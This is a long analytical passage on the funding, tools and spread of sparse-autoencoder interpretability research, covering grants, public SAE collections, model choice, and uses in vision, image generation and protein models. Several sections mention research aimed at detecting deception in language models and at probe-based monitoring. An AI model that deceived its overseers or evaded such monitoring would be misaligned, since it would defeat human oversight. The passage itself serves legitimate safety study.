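Open Philanthropy was much more specific in 2025. Its *Request for Proposals* offered roughly $40 million over five months for technical AI safety research in 21 areas. Grants could range from $50,000 to $5 million and could include start-up money for new professors. Seven areas came under "model transparency", but the funder particularly favoured only one of them, applying interpretability to "useful and realistic tasks" such as steering models or finding inputs that make them misbehave. Its reasoning was that researchers had found few cases where interpretability beat methods that use only inputs and outputs.

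In the detailed criteria of its *TAIS RFP* (2025), Open Philanthropy called sparse dictionary learning "a significant breakthrough" but encouraged applicants to go beyond it. Applicants seeking new kinds of features had to name the limitation of SAEs they wanted to address. Open Philanthropy preferred substantially different techniques to small changes that improve a score on an established metric. For probes that monitor a model, it required comparisons with strong alternatives, such as training the model itself to classify the same examples.

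It also offered money for interpretability benchmarks and recommended SAEBench, an existing set of tests for SAEs, where suitable. So a safety funder may have paid for a benchmarking paper for safety reasons, even if the paper includes no experiment on deception.

Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, went further in 2026. Its pilot programme offered $300,000 to $1 million per project for methods that detect deceptive behaviour in language models or steer models away from it. Schmidt Sciences wanted tools that "outperform baselines that do not rely on access to weights", meaning that methods that look inside the model should beat those that don't. The call explicitly excluded work on SAE training objectives that didn't test monitoring or steering. Of the three SAE papers from the 2024 MATS cohort, the one proposing a new training method would probably have needed an extra experiment to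 qualify.

Schmidt Sciences was also willing to fund negative results, including evidence that ordinary training consistently outperforms interpretability-based steering. Its *AI Interpretability* describes a related competition in which some teams try to detect deception without knowing beforehand what kind to look for. That is a harder test than most SAE demonstrations, where the researchers knew what they hoped to find.

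In a separate call for proposals on the "science of trustworthy AI", Schmidt Sciences offered up to $5 million per project for research on understanding, predicting and controlling risks from the most advanced systems.

These funders limited their grants to fewer kinds of work during the same years that the workshops began accepting a wider range of papers. Both could happen because researchers don't need a safety grant to submit a paper to a workshop.

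### Public money for alignment

UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million. The total later reached £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and the first round had 60 grantees. The project's partners include Anthropic, Schmidt Sciences, the Canadian AI Safety Institute, the Canadian research organisation CIFAR, and UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public research funder.

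The project funds alignment research in general, so its total can't be counted as interpretability funding. Its money comes from governments, charities and AI companies.

### Paying for a community

Some funding was meant to bring people together or teach newcomers. The organisers of the 2025 workshop at CVPR, the computer-vision conference, asked for money through Manifund, a website where donors can back individual projects. In their application, they wrote that most interpretability researchers were moving to language models and neglecting image models. They wanted to understand the algorithms inside vision systems and reduce problems such as bias and hallucination.

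Neel Nanda, who had encouraged them to apply, gave a different reason for contributing. He considered mechanistic interpretability an impactful part of safety research and wrote, "I care about there being a thriving academic field". He said the workshop would have gone ahead anyway, but his money could pay for extras such as dinners for speakers and organisers. He hoped workshops would lead to collaborations and introduce junior researchers to senior ones.

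Open Philanthropy also paid for an online course on mechanistic interpretability and free YouTube videos, according to Longterm Wiki's *Sincxpress Education — Mechanistic Interpretability Course Development*. The grant came from its budget for building capacity to deal with global catastrophic risks. People who take such a course or attend the CVPR workshop may have no interest in catastrophic risk.

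The main awards can be sorted by what the funder chiefly wanted.

| Award or call | Amount | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| NSF grant for NDIF, 2024 | $9 million | Scientific infrastructure |
| Open Philanthropy alignment projects, 2022 | $14.5 million | Safety, including work unrelated to interpretability |
| Open Philanthropy grants to Bau's group, November 2022 to 2024 | $1.77 million | Interpretability research, for safety reasons |
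| Open Philanthropy call, 2025 | About $40 million planned | Safety, in 21 research areas |
| Schmidt Sciences interpretability pilot, 2026 | $0.3–1 million per project | Safety, specifically deception |
| UK Alignment Project, from 2025 | £27 million | Safety, all alignment research |
| Manifund contribution to the CVPR workshop, 2025 | "A bit of funding" | Field-building |

Adding up the amounts would not give the field's budget. Some are grants, others are plans, and several cover far more than interpretability.

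### How much of the boom does funding explain?

Safety money helped some influential academics. Besides the NSF award, the NNsight paper acknowledges Open Philanthropy's support for six of its authors, including Bau and Marks, and Manifund's support for a seventh. An eighth had an ordinary postdoctoral fellowship. The paper therefore had both a government grant for general infrastructure and philanthropic grants for reducing AI risk. But Bau had been studying the insides of image models since at least 2017, so the grants expanded an existing research programme.

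The known grants to individual groups are too small to have paid for the work behind hundreds of workshop submissions by themselves. At an assumed cost of $100,000 per researcher per year, Bau's largest grant would support five or six people for two years.

The two Schmidt calls cannot have funded the papers submitted to the 2026 ICML workshop, because submissions closed on 8 May and the calls stayed open until 17 and 26 May. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call could have funded some of those papers, but it came too late to fund any at the 2024 workshop. Student interest, described earlier, probably mattered more at the start.

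Unlike a research grant, shared infrastructure makes every kind of study cheaper. A linguist can use NDIF to study verb agreement on the same terms as somebody looking for signs of deception. The linguist may even gain more, because MATS gives its fellows money for computing, while a doctoral student in linguistics may have none. If so, free access would tend to increase the share of papers without a safety goal, even though some of the people who built the service had safety funding. The size of this effect depends on what people run on NDIF, which the headline figures on its site don't show.

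The sources of funding are also only partly visible. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, which tracks grants for AI safety, could not give a total for Coefficient Giving's unpublished grants. The organisation reportedly gave around $1 billion in total in 2025. Universities pay many of the salaries and student stipends behind these papers, and nobody labels that spending as "interpretability" or "safety". Even a complete list of grants would not reliably show why researchers chose this work, because applicants describe their work in the terms a funder asks for. In 2025, Open Philanthropy warned applicants that it might ask them to connect their proposals to its concerns about AI risk.

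## Why do so many papers study the same small models?

NDIF's free service lets a doctoral student run experiments on a model with 405 billion parameters, but many researchers still study GPT-2 small, which has 117 million, or one of a handful of models with 2 to 9 billion. For studies that use SAEs, a good part of the reason is that training SAEs on all of a large model's layers takes much more compute than running the model. Researchers therefore tend to pick a model for which somebody else has already trained them.

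### The price of covering every layer

Training a single SAE doesn't take much compute. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) describes how Google DeepMind trained a public set of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models. One training step for an SAE with 131,000 features took 45 milliseconds on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips. Each step used 4,096 activations, and an SAE of that size trained on 8 billion, so the whole run would take about a day.

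Most of the computing power goes into training SAEs many times over. The group trained separate SAEs on the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream at each of the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B and the 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B. That makes 204 places, and at many of them the group trained more than one size of SAE. The main release contains over 400 SAEs, or over 2,000 counting versions with different numbers of active features. For Gemma 2 27B, the group covered only three layers. The project used more than a fifth of the computing power that OpenAI used to train GPT-3, its 175-billion-parameter model of 2020.

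It also needed a lot of disk space. An activation in Gemma 2 9B has about 3,600 numbers of four bytes each, so 8 billion activations from one place in one layer fill about 100 tebibytes. Lieberum and colleagues saved about 20 pebibytes in total, or over 22 million gigabytes. They calculated that keeping the files for 10 to 100 days typically cost at most a tenth as much as running the language model once more to regenerate them. The disks also had to be fast, because training one SAE on the 9B model required reading more than a gibibyte per second.

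Saved activations are useful because researchers rarely know the right settings beforehand. The hardest setting to guess is λ, the weight on the sparsity penalty, because its effect depends on how large the activations are. If every activation doubles, the squared error in the loss quadruples, while the L1 penalty only doubles. Gemma Scope's penalty wouldn't change, because it counts the active features instead of adding up their strengths, which also removes the incentive for shrinkage. Activation sizes can differ by several orders of magnitude between layers, so Lieberum and colleagues rescaled them to a common size before training.

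*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) shows how much the settings can vary. Its SAEs used a λ of 0.01 for four models with up to 8 billion parameters, 3 for Gemma 4 26B, and 300 or 700 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B. The paper attributes the higher values to larger activations, about 34 times as large in gpt-oss. By the reasoning above, that calls for a λ about 34 times as high, but 300 is 30,000 times as high. Something else must have mattered too, and a researcher would probably have to find such a value by trial and error.

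Some approaches require fewer resources. *Group-SAE* (2024) trains one SAE for a whole group of layers, and *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) uses a single layer of each model. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) reports training SAEs on two small Qwen models with a software library's default settings and no model-specific tuning. These shortcuts are reasonable for many questions, but a researcher who wants to trace a circuit from feature to feature needs dictionaries at many layers, which is why Lieberum and colleagues covered every layer.

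### Dictionaries that anyone can download

Other groups have since released collections of their own.

| Collection | Released | Models | Layers covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | August 2024 | Gemma 2: 2B, 9B and 27B | All, except only three of the 27B model's |
| Llama Scope | October 2024 | Llama 3.1: 8B | All |
| Gemma Scope 2 | December 2025 | Gemma 3: 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B | All |
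| Qwen-Scope | May 2026 | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, 1.7B to 35B | All, residual stream only |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAE | June 2026 | Qwen3 chat models: 1.7B, 4B and 8B | All, except only the first nine of the 8B model's |

*Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) came from a university-led team, most of them at Fudan University in Shanghai. They trained 256 dictionaries, two sizes at each of four places in each of 32 layers, with transcoders at one of the four places. They wanted to spare others "redundant SAE training" and hoped that open dictionaries would become a "common language" for the field. Anthropic and OpenAI had trained much larger dictionaries, including one with 16 million features for GPT-4, but only for models that outsiders can't run themselves.

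In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) added SAEs for the chat versions of the models and transcoders for every layer, but trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest models. Cross-layer transcoders need a separate decoder from each layer to itself and to every later one, so a 10-layer model needs 55 decoders and a 20-layer model needs 210. Doubling the number of layers therefore nearly quadruples the parameters. The project stored about 110 petabytes of data, around five times as much as the first Gemma Scope, according to Open Source For You's *Google DeepMind Open Sources Gemma Scope 2*.

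Google DeepMind's interpretability team released the collection even though it had by then given fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority, according to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*. University groups therefore have a very good set of tools whose makers are less interested in improving them.

*Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers the largest models in the table, including two that use only part of their parameters on each token. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which introduces the Qwen3-Instruct collection, points out that Qwen-Scope relied on private training text. The Qwen3-Instruct collection used public text, so an outsider could repeat the training, but it covers less of the 8B model than Qwen-Scope does.

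### How the tools narrow the choice

Three shared tools do for small models roughly what NNsight does for large ones. TransformerLens, a library by Neel Nanda and Joseph Bloom, loads different open models into one format and gives the same parts the same names. Code for patching an attention head in GPT-2 small will therefore work with minor changes on Pythia, a family of open models of many sizes. SAELens is a library for training and loading SAEs. Neuronpedia, a website that Johnny Lin and Bloom announced in March 2024, lets people look up a feature, read the texts that activate it and try steering with it in a browser.

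All three make some models much more convenient to study than others. With SAELens, a researcher can load a released dictionary in a few lines of code, but has to go through the whole training process described above if the model doesn't have one. Even the download page for one set of Gemma 3 dictionaries, Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*, includes sample code whose suggested example is a dictionary for the older GPT-2 small.

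Benchmarks also encourage researchers to study the same models. *MIB* (2025), a circuit-finding benchmark, uses GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, and cites their prominence in the field as one reason for choosing them. Anyone who wants a place on its leaderboard has another reason to study these four. Toolmakers presumably also supported the models that people were already using, so it is hard to tell how much of the concentration the tools caused.

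### Which models do the papers name?

Two sets of papers from 2025 and 2026 give a rough picture. The first comes from the 2025 Interplay workshop, on how models' behaviour relates to their internals. Only six of 24 abstracts from its list of accepted papers name a model. The second is ten SAE studies whose models Lamsiyah and colleagues mention in their survey. Neither set is a random sample, and a paper that uses several model families appears in several rows.

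| Model family | Workshop abstracts (of 6) | SAE studies (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 4 | 5 |
| Gemma | 2 | 4 |
| GPT-2 | 2 | 1 |
| Pythia | 2 | 0 |
| Other | 2 | 1 |

Of the two groups, the SAE studies are more concentrated on a few models. Nine of the ten use Llama, Gemma or GPT-2, all of which have public dictionaries, and the tenth studies a text-retrieval model. Four use Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-2 small is less dominant than its reputation suggests.

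The workshop papers cover a wider range of models, at least when they don't depend on dictionaries. One abstract names no model but reports experiments on 16 language and vision-language models with 3 to 90 billion parameters. Another paper describes probes trained on 16 models from eight families.

Researchers adopt new dictionaries, but they also keep using old models. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) used Gemma Scope 2 within about five months of its release. *What Survives Distillation?* (2026) compares GPT-2, which OpenAI released seven years earlier, with DistilGPT-2, a smaller copy.

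### One dictionary, many papers

At least 64 of the 138 studies in Lamsiyah and colleagues' survey use or compare existing dictionaries rather than mainly building new ones. Reusing dictionaries lets two groups examine the same numbered feature, and a student can check a published result on one graphics card in an afternoon. A group can also repeat its experiment on a second public collection, as one study of probes did when it moved from Gemma 2 9B to Llama 3.1 8B.

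But any flaw in a released SAE affects every paper that uses it. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested dozens of released SAEs for one such problem. In many models, a few tokens produce activations vastly larger than the rest, and these can dominate the usual measures of reconstruction. The paper reports the share of variance an SAE fails to explain, where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than always guessing the average. For an OpenAI SAE with 32,000 features on GPT-2, the figure was 0.177 overall and 0.182 for ordinary content, so the huge values hardly affected it.

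One Qwen-Scope dictionary did far worse. Its figure was 1.02 on all activations, and about 178 when the paper measured the error against the ordinary content. The comparison is a little unfair, because Qwen-Scope's makers had filtered out very large activations and the test included them. But they didn't give the exact threshold, so a user can't apply the same filter. If ten papers ran this dictionary on every token and agreed, that would be weak evidence, because they would all share the same error.

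The availability of dictionaries can also skew comparisons between methods. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss a benchmark for making Llama 3.1 8B answer in a chosen language, on which a simple direction in activation space scored 84.5 and an SAE-based method scored 42.3. The SAE method could use only the layers for which dictionaries existed, so some of the gap may come from a poor choice of layers rather than from SAEs themselves.

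A dictionary may also stop fitting a model once developers change it. McDougall and colleagues started training their chat-model SAEs from the base-model ones, because earlier work had found that most features carry over. But in one of the workshop papers, dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B poorly reconstructed the activations of PaliGemma 2, a version of the model that also takes images, and 37% of the features were less active than before.

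### Do the findings hold in larger models?

Some findings from one model do hold in others. The workshop paper on 16 models found much the same pattern in all of them. Information about a word's identity was easiest to read in early layers, while information about its grammatical form stayed readable throughout. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) reports that models trained from different random starts developed in strikingly similar ways, with only slight differences in timing. The Dallas example also came out much the same in Llama 3.1 8B as in Anthropic's own model.

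Other results have not carried over as well to larger models. Transcoders compared favourably with SAEs on GPT-2 small, but on Gemma 2 2B they did worse than SAEs trained on the MLP output. In a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, the standard methods for finding components still worked, but the researchers only partly understood what the components did.

Architecture may be a bigger issue than size, though. In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) compared three Pythia models with three Qwen2.5 models of similar sizes. In Pythia, as in GPT-2, every attention head has its own weights for reading from earlier tokens. In Qwen2.5, as in most recent models, several heads share some of these weights. Venkatesh removed heads one by one, starting with the most important, and counted how many it took to cut the model's performance on a task by 80%.

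| Task | Pythia (160M, 1.4B, 6.9B) | Qwen2.5 (0.5B, 1.5B, 7B) |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 5, 2, 3 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | over 20, 22, 28 | 2, 6, 6 |
| Recalling facts | 135, 50, 93 | 1, 1, 1 |

The numbers differ much more between the two families than between sizes. If that holds generally, a circuit from GPT-2 small could be a poor guide even to a modern model of the same size. Venkatesh concludes that the largest deployed models may be easier to analyse than people assume.

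I would be cautious about that.

In the two larger Qwen models, the decisive head for both names and facts is in the first layer. A head that early may supply something nearly every task needs, so removing it would break the model without revealing much about either circuit. Removing random heads from the middle layers did no damage, but that doesn't rule this out. The two families were also trained on different data, and the preprint contradicts itself about the smallest Qwen model, which loses its facts after one head is removed according to a table, but after eight according to the text.

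The tasks may be a bigger obstacle than the models. According to *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025), most current work interprets one fixed task in one model. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) adds that many studies look only at the next token, and warns that the results may not apply to realistic use. The indirect-object task ends once the model writes "Mary". A model that reasons at length writes thousands of tokens and rereads its earlier ones as it goes, and an agent also reads the results of its actions. A circuit for a single word can't show how a plan in the first paragraph affects an action 50 steps later.

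Small models also can't produce some behaviours. MIB says that analysing how a model does a task generally means little unless the model can do the task well. GPT-2 small, for example, can't carry out a long deception, so it has no circuit for one.

### Does it matter that the best models are closed?

Orgad and colleagues write that worries about frontier models motivate much of this research, but most interpretability methods need a model's weights, and companies don't release the weights of many frontier models. One could conclude that academics are studying the wrong models.

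In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that open-weight models could do roughly what the best closed models had done only about four months earlier. Capable open models can also be dangerous, so they are worth studying for their own sake. But models with similar abilities may work differently inside. Closed models are trained differently, and outsiders can't check whether they hide information in the same way as open ones.

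For most academic papers, though, other limits matter before closed weights do. Researchers need a model's weights, the computing power to run it, and, if they use SAEs, a dictionary for it. Claude's weights are closed. The 405-billion-parameter Llama has open weights, and NDIF supplies the computing power, but none of the collections above includes a dictionary for it. Gemma 2 2B meets all three requirements, and its parameters take up only about 5 gigabytes.

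Public SAEs also come out well after the models they are trained on. Google released Gemma 3 in March 2025 and Gemma Scope 2, its set of SAEs for those models, nine months later. That delay is more than twice Epoch's estimate of the gap between open and closed models. The largest models covered by any of these collections have 35 billion parameters, less than a tenth as many as the big Llama. If a developer released the weights of a frontier model, researchers who use probes or patching would therefore benefit immediately, but those who rely on public SAEs would have to wait for somebody to pay for a new set.

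## How did sparse autoencoders spread to vision, biology and other fields?

Researchers can sometimes train their own SAE for an image model instead of waiting for a released one, because training can take fairly little compute. In *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) trained each of their SAEs on a single graphics card. The method also carries over easily to models that don't process text, because an SAE works on lists of numbers and its loss function doesn't involve words.

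Nor does it need labels, which *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) gives as its advantage over probes.

The move to images was partly a return to earlier work. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) mention in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that researchers had trained SAEs directly on pictures, such as handwritten digits, and that these SAEs learned features like edges. There was no other network to interpret, so the features described only the pictures.

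### What one activation describes

Two things change between fields: what a single activation stands for, and how researchers work out what a feature means.

| Type of model | One activation describes | A common way to interpret a feature |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | A token | Read the texts that activate it |
| Image-text model | A whole image or caption | Compare its direction with those of known words |
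| Text-to-image model | A patch of the picture at one step | See where it is active, or switch it on |
| Protein language model | An amino acid in its sequence | Compare it with what biologists know about that position |
| Text-embedding model | A whole headline or speech | Ask a language model what the texts share |

When an activation covers a whole image, a feature's strength shows whether a property is present but not where. Tolooshams, Shen and Anandkumar (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability with Sparse Autoencoder Neural Operators*, moved a handwritten digit across a frame and found that a standard SAE kept switching features. When they replaced each feature's single number with a map of its strength across the image, their SAE used mostly the same features throughout, and the active area of each map moved with the digit.

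Text-to-image diffusion models largely avoid this problem because the SAE processes each patch separately, so researchers can see where a feature is active. But these models start from random noise and remove it over many steps, and a feature learned from late steps might not apply to early ones. One group trained a separate SAE for every step. Others have trained one SAE on all the steps, or used a model that needs only one step.

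### Naming the features of CLIP

CLIP turns images and captions into lists of numbers, and is trained to give an image and its caption similar lists. Many other systems use it as a component, including the image generator Stable Diffusion. Zaigrajew and colleagues in Warsaw studied a version that produces 768 numbers per image, and trained SAEs with 6,144, 12,288 and 24,576 features.

They wanted the number of active features to vary, since an image of a busy street contains more concepts than one of a clear sky. Their "Matryoshka" SAE rebuilds each activation several times during training, first from the 64 strongest features, then from the 128 strongest, and so on up to the full dictionary. Training reduces a weighted sum of all the errors, so the strongest features alone have to give a reasonable approximation of the activation. Bussmann and Leask, two of the MATS scholars described earlier,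 independently proposed much the same design with Nanda.

With 6,144 features and extra weight on the smaller sets, the SAE left only 0.7% of the variance unexplained. About 83% of the features were inactive for each image, but the roughly 1,050 active ones still outnumbered the 768 numbers in the original activation. That is too many to give a short explanation of a picture.

Zaigrajew and colleagues named the features with a method from *Discover-then-Name* (Rao, Mahajan and colleagues, 2024). They ran common caption words through CLIP's text encoder and looked for the word whose vector was closest in direction to the feature's. The strictest test required a similarity that was above 0.42 and at least twice that of the next-best word, and it allowed no more than one word per feature.

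Only 140 of the 6,144 features passed. The largest dictionary had slightly fewer, 121 of 24,576, while an ordinary SAE that kept the 64 strongest features had 238 of 6,144. So better reconstruction didn't produce more features that the researchers could name.

Part of the shortage comes from the test, which requires a feature's best match to be at least twice as good as its second. The word list included "blue", "blau" and "bleu", so a feature for blue that matches the English word at 0.60 and the French one at 0.55 fails. Because the test uses CLIP to name CLIP's own features, the researchers also checked the matches by hand. One feature they named "smile" was most active on smiling faces and on captions about smiling.

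They wanted to explain and debug the model. They trained a simple classifier to tell men from women using CLIP's output for photographs of celebrities, then raised the activation of individual features to see how its answer changed. As expected, the features for beards moved the answer towards "male" and those for blonde hair moved it towards "female". Glasses also moved it somewhat towards "male", which could matter to someone planning to use the classifier. The paper's impact statement mentions no specific effects on society.

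### Turning a bunny into a pig

In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on SDXL Turbo, a text-to-image model that can produce a picture in one step. They used four of the eleven blocks through which the prompt affects the picture. Each picture yields a 16-by-16 grid of activations per block, so 1.5 million prompts gave 384 million training examples. Their best SAEs had 5,120 features, of which 160 were active at each position. Without further training, the same SAEs also worked when SDXL Turbo used four steps, and on the original SDXL model, which uses many more.

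To test the features, the group used a method related to activation patching. They ran the model on two prompts that differed in one respect, such as "pig" and "bunny", with the same starting noise. A separate program marked the area each animal occupied. They then generated the bunny again, adding features from the pig's area and subtracting features from the bunny's. They used CLIP to measure how well the result fitted the pig prompt, and they also measured how much the picture had changed.

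For a given amount of change, SAE features fitted the new prompt better than neurons did on eight of nine kinds of edit. They also beat the simpler method of transferring the whole activation. The exception was deleting an object, where a common failure was that the object moved elsewhere.

The simpler method was still highly effective, though, and the SAE results approached it as the researchers transferred more features, as expected, since all the features together approximately rebuild the activation. The advantage of features is that researchers can transfer just a few of them. The comparison used only 296 examples in which the researchers had confirmed that the pictures and marked areas looked right, so it is weaker evidence about messier images.

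Surkov and colleagues mainly studied how the model makes a picture. Based on the features, one block seems to handle composition, another to add details, and a third to set colour and style. They couldn't work out what the fourth does. They mention deepfakes as a reason to understand such models, but ran no experiment on detecting deepfakes.

### Blocking unwanted pictures

In *SAeUron*, Cywiński and Deja (2025) had the more practical aim of stopping Stable Diffusion from producing content such as pornography or copies of an artist's style. This is a kind of safety work, but it concerns what people make with a model rather than whether the model deceives them.

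They trained one SAE for styles and one for objects, using activations from all 50 denoising steps and the BatchTopK method that came out of MATS. To find the features for a concept, they calculated each feature's share of total activity on pictures with the concept and subtracted its share on pictures without it. For example, a feature with 4% of the activity on cartoons and 0.1% elsewhere scores 0.039. A feature with 4% everywhere scores zero, so they would not select it. On average, they selected about two features per object.

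When one of these features is unusually active during generation, SAeUron multiplies its activation by a negative number, so the decoder subtracts the feature's direction instead of adding it. Cywiński and Deja tested this on a benchmark with 50 styles and 20 objects, comparing it with methods that mostly retrain the model itself.

| Task and method | Blocked the target | Kept other concepts of the same kind | Kept concepts of the other kind | Average |
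|---|---|---|---|---|
| Styles: SAeUron | 96.8% | 98.7% | 98.1% | 97.9% |
| Styles: best rival (ESD) | 98.6% | 81.0% | 94.0% | 91.2% |
| Objects: SAeUron | 84.2% | 90.1% | 76.8% | 83.7% |
| Objects: best rival (SalUn) | 86.9% | 96.4% | 99.6% | 94.3% |

SAeUron also held up much better when an attacker added a few tokens to the prompt to bring the blocked concept back. It slowed generation by about 10%. SAeUron is one of the clearer cases of SAEs beating established methods at a practical task, at least when the blocked concept is a style.

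But the SAEs were trained on pictures of the same styles and objects as the benchmark, though with different prompts. SAeUron was less accurate on concepts the SAEs hadn't seen in training, which matters for a content filter because its operator can't list every unwanted picture beforehand.

*SAEmnesia* (2025) argues that SAeUron can spread one concept over several features, which makes the concept harder to remove. Cywiński and Deja's own SAeUron results give this some support. Even randomly chosen features identified the object in a picture well above chance, so information about objects must be fairly widespread among the features. *SAEmnesia* instead trains the SAE with labels. This gives up the label-free training that made SAEs easy to move between fields, but that is reasonable if the researcher already knows what to remove.

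### Looking for concepts nobody has named

Peng and colleagues generalize this distinction. In some tasks the concept is an input, which a researcher names and then wants to detect, remove or make the model talk about. In others the concept is the output, as when somebody asks what makes people click on a headline. Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are especially useful when the concept is the output, even if simpler methods often beat them when it is an input.

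Part of their explanation is that an SAE's code can't contain more information about a text than the activation it came from, so a classifier trained on the original activation with labels has at least as much information to use. But unlike an SAE, that classifier can't identify concepts that nobody labeled.

Their main example is a study by Movva and colleagues of news headlines and how much attention each received. It worked in three steps.

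1. They trained an SAE on embeddings of the headlines. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a whole text.
2. They selected the features that best predicted engagement.
3. A language model described each selected feature, which turned it into a hypothesis such as "headlines about protests get more clicks".

This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model directly, counting phrases, or using a topic model, which sorts texts into themes. Human raters also found the hypotheses more helpful. Movva also co-wrote the position paper, so this isn't an independent endorsement.

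An unreliable feature does less harm when it is used to suggest a hypothesis than when it is used as a detector. Suppose a "protest" feature is active on only 60 of 100 headlines about protests. A detector built on it would miss the other 40. A researcher who only needs the hypothesis can have a language model label all 100 headlines for protests, then test the hypothesis on those labels without using the SAE again.

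That check should use headlines that weren't used to choose the features. Even if none of a dictionary's 5,000 features is related to engagement, about 50 will pass a test with a 1% false-positive rate.

The same approach can help audit AI systems. Movva and colleagues applied it to human judgements of chatbot answers, which companies use to train models. They found that people often preferred toxic responses and tended to reject ones that emphasised environmental sustainability. Developers might not have thought to look for these preferences, and could act on the findings before training a model.

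I find the distinction useful, but it only describes a tendency. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that SAeUron starts from a named style and still outperforms its rivals. They also count transcoders and similar methods as SAEs, and one of their two main examples of success, Anthropic's work on how Claude plans a rhyme, used transcoders.

Other uses of SAEs on text are less about discovery or explanation. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss LangSAE, which removes information about language from embeddings so that a search engine can match a question with passages in other languages. Researchers strengthened this kind of information in the benchmark on making Llama answer in a chosen language. The survey also covers topic models, including one by Zheng and colleagues (2026), and classes them as interpretable systems for a task rather than explanations of an existing model. Such a topic model may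 sort documents very well but reveal little about how a language model processes them.

### What does a protein feature explain?

A protein language model treats a protein as text, with the amino acids in its chain as tokens. Adams and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on such models and found features that predict properties like thermostability, a protein's ability to withstand heat. Their aim was scientific discovery, and their title describes a move from mechanistic interpretability to "mechanistic biology". Peng and colleagues describe the results as hypotheses about how a protein's structure determines its function. Other groups have applied SAEs to other biological models, including Evo 2, a model of genomes.

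Biologists have recorded what many positions in many proteins do, so researchers can compare a feature with those records. For example, a hypothetical feature might be active at 50 positions, 40 of which are known binding sites, where the protein attaches to another molecule. If the records list 100 such sites in the same proteins, then 80% of the feature's active positions are known sites, and it finds 40% of those listed. The other 10 positions are either mistakes or unrecorded binding sites. Researchers could test them experimentally and might discover new sites.

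A protein model's feature might match a known site because of patterns in the training sequences that any network would pass on, so the match alone doesn't show what the feature explains. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite an experiment in which SAEs trained on randomised models scored about as well on some interpretability measures as those trained on real ones. A researcher can check for this problem by training another SAE on a protein model with random weights and counting how many known sites its features match.

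If the real model does much better, the feature probably reflects something the model learned. To test whether the model also uses it, the researcher can lower the feature's activation and check whether the predictions at those positions change as expected.

Neither test establishes anything about the organism. Proteins from microbes that live in hot springs tend to tolerate heat, and related microbes have similar protein sequences, so a feature that predicts thermostability may only detect a family of microbes. To find out, biologists would have to change the relevant amino acids and measure whether the protein still tolerates heat. If it does, the model would have learned a shortcut, though the feature could still describe the model correctly.

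In medicine, the goal may be to find the shortcuts a model relies on. Peng and colleagues suggest using SAEs to find illegitimate features in models that predict health outcomes. A model might predict pneumonia from an X-ray partly because it recognises the machine used at a hospital with many pneumonia patients. Finding a feature for that machine would be very useful to the hospital, even though it would help explain only the model and its training data, not pneumonia. Other researchers have used SAEs to generate interpretable reports from X-rays.

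Linguists have a similar problem. In an abstract listed for the 2025 Interplay workshop, Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald describe using a patching method, rather than SAEs, to intervene on the activations of language models processing English questions and relative clauses. The models handled these constructions in similar ways, as linguistic theories would predict. The researchers argue that such analyses can advance those theories, but it is just as hard here to tell whether the result concerns English, the models or the text they learned from.

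### Did the safety goal fade, or did it gain a check?

None of these studies looks for deception or hidden aims in an AI system. One could see this as evidence that the original purpose was fading as the methods spread.

I think it is weak evidence, because newcomers with other aims can lower the share of safety work without anyone changing their goals, as with the academics who took up interpretability after 2023. A lower share still matters to a funder who assumes that money for better SAEs will mostly serve safety.

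The other reading is that these fields give safety researchers a badly needed way to test dictionaries against known features. Biologists have at least a partial list of the true features of proteins, while nobody has one for language models, a problem Sharkey already faced in 2022. Researchers could take 100 well-established properties of proteins and count how many a dictionary contains. If it missed 40, it would be hard to feel reassured when a similar dictionary for a chatbot showed no sign of deception.

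A good score would be less informative, because binding sites are common and well defined, while a plan to deceive may be rare, abstract and spread over many tokens.

The checks in the image studies are also less independent than they look. Zaigrajew and colleagues used CLIP to name CLIP's features. Surkov and colleagues used CLIP to evaluate edited pictures, and the SAeUron benchmark uses trained classifiers to detect whether a style has been removed. Any of these models can miss the same things as the model under study. Measuring a protein in a laboratory avoids this problem, but it takes far longer than computing a similarity score.

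## What do the papers say they are for?

Lamsiyah and colleagues surveyed 138 studies of SAEs in language processing. About one in eight has AI safety as its main topic, and that share didn't fall between 2024 and 2026. But topic is only one way to judge whether a study serves a safety goal, and other ways can give quite different answers.

### Four ways to count

Someone counting safety papers could look for any of four things:

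1. **A safety sentence.** In the introduction, the researchers say that their work will help make AI systems safer.
2. **A safety topic.** The study is mainly about something like harmful requests or backdoors.
3. **A safety experiment.** The researchers test whether their method detects or prevents a harmful behaviour.
4. **A use.** Somebody else relies on the result to make a system safer.

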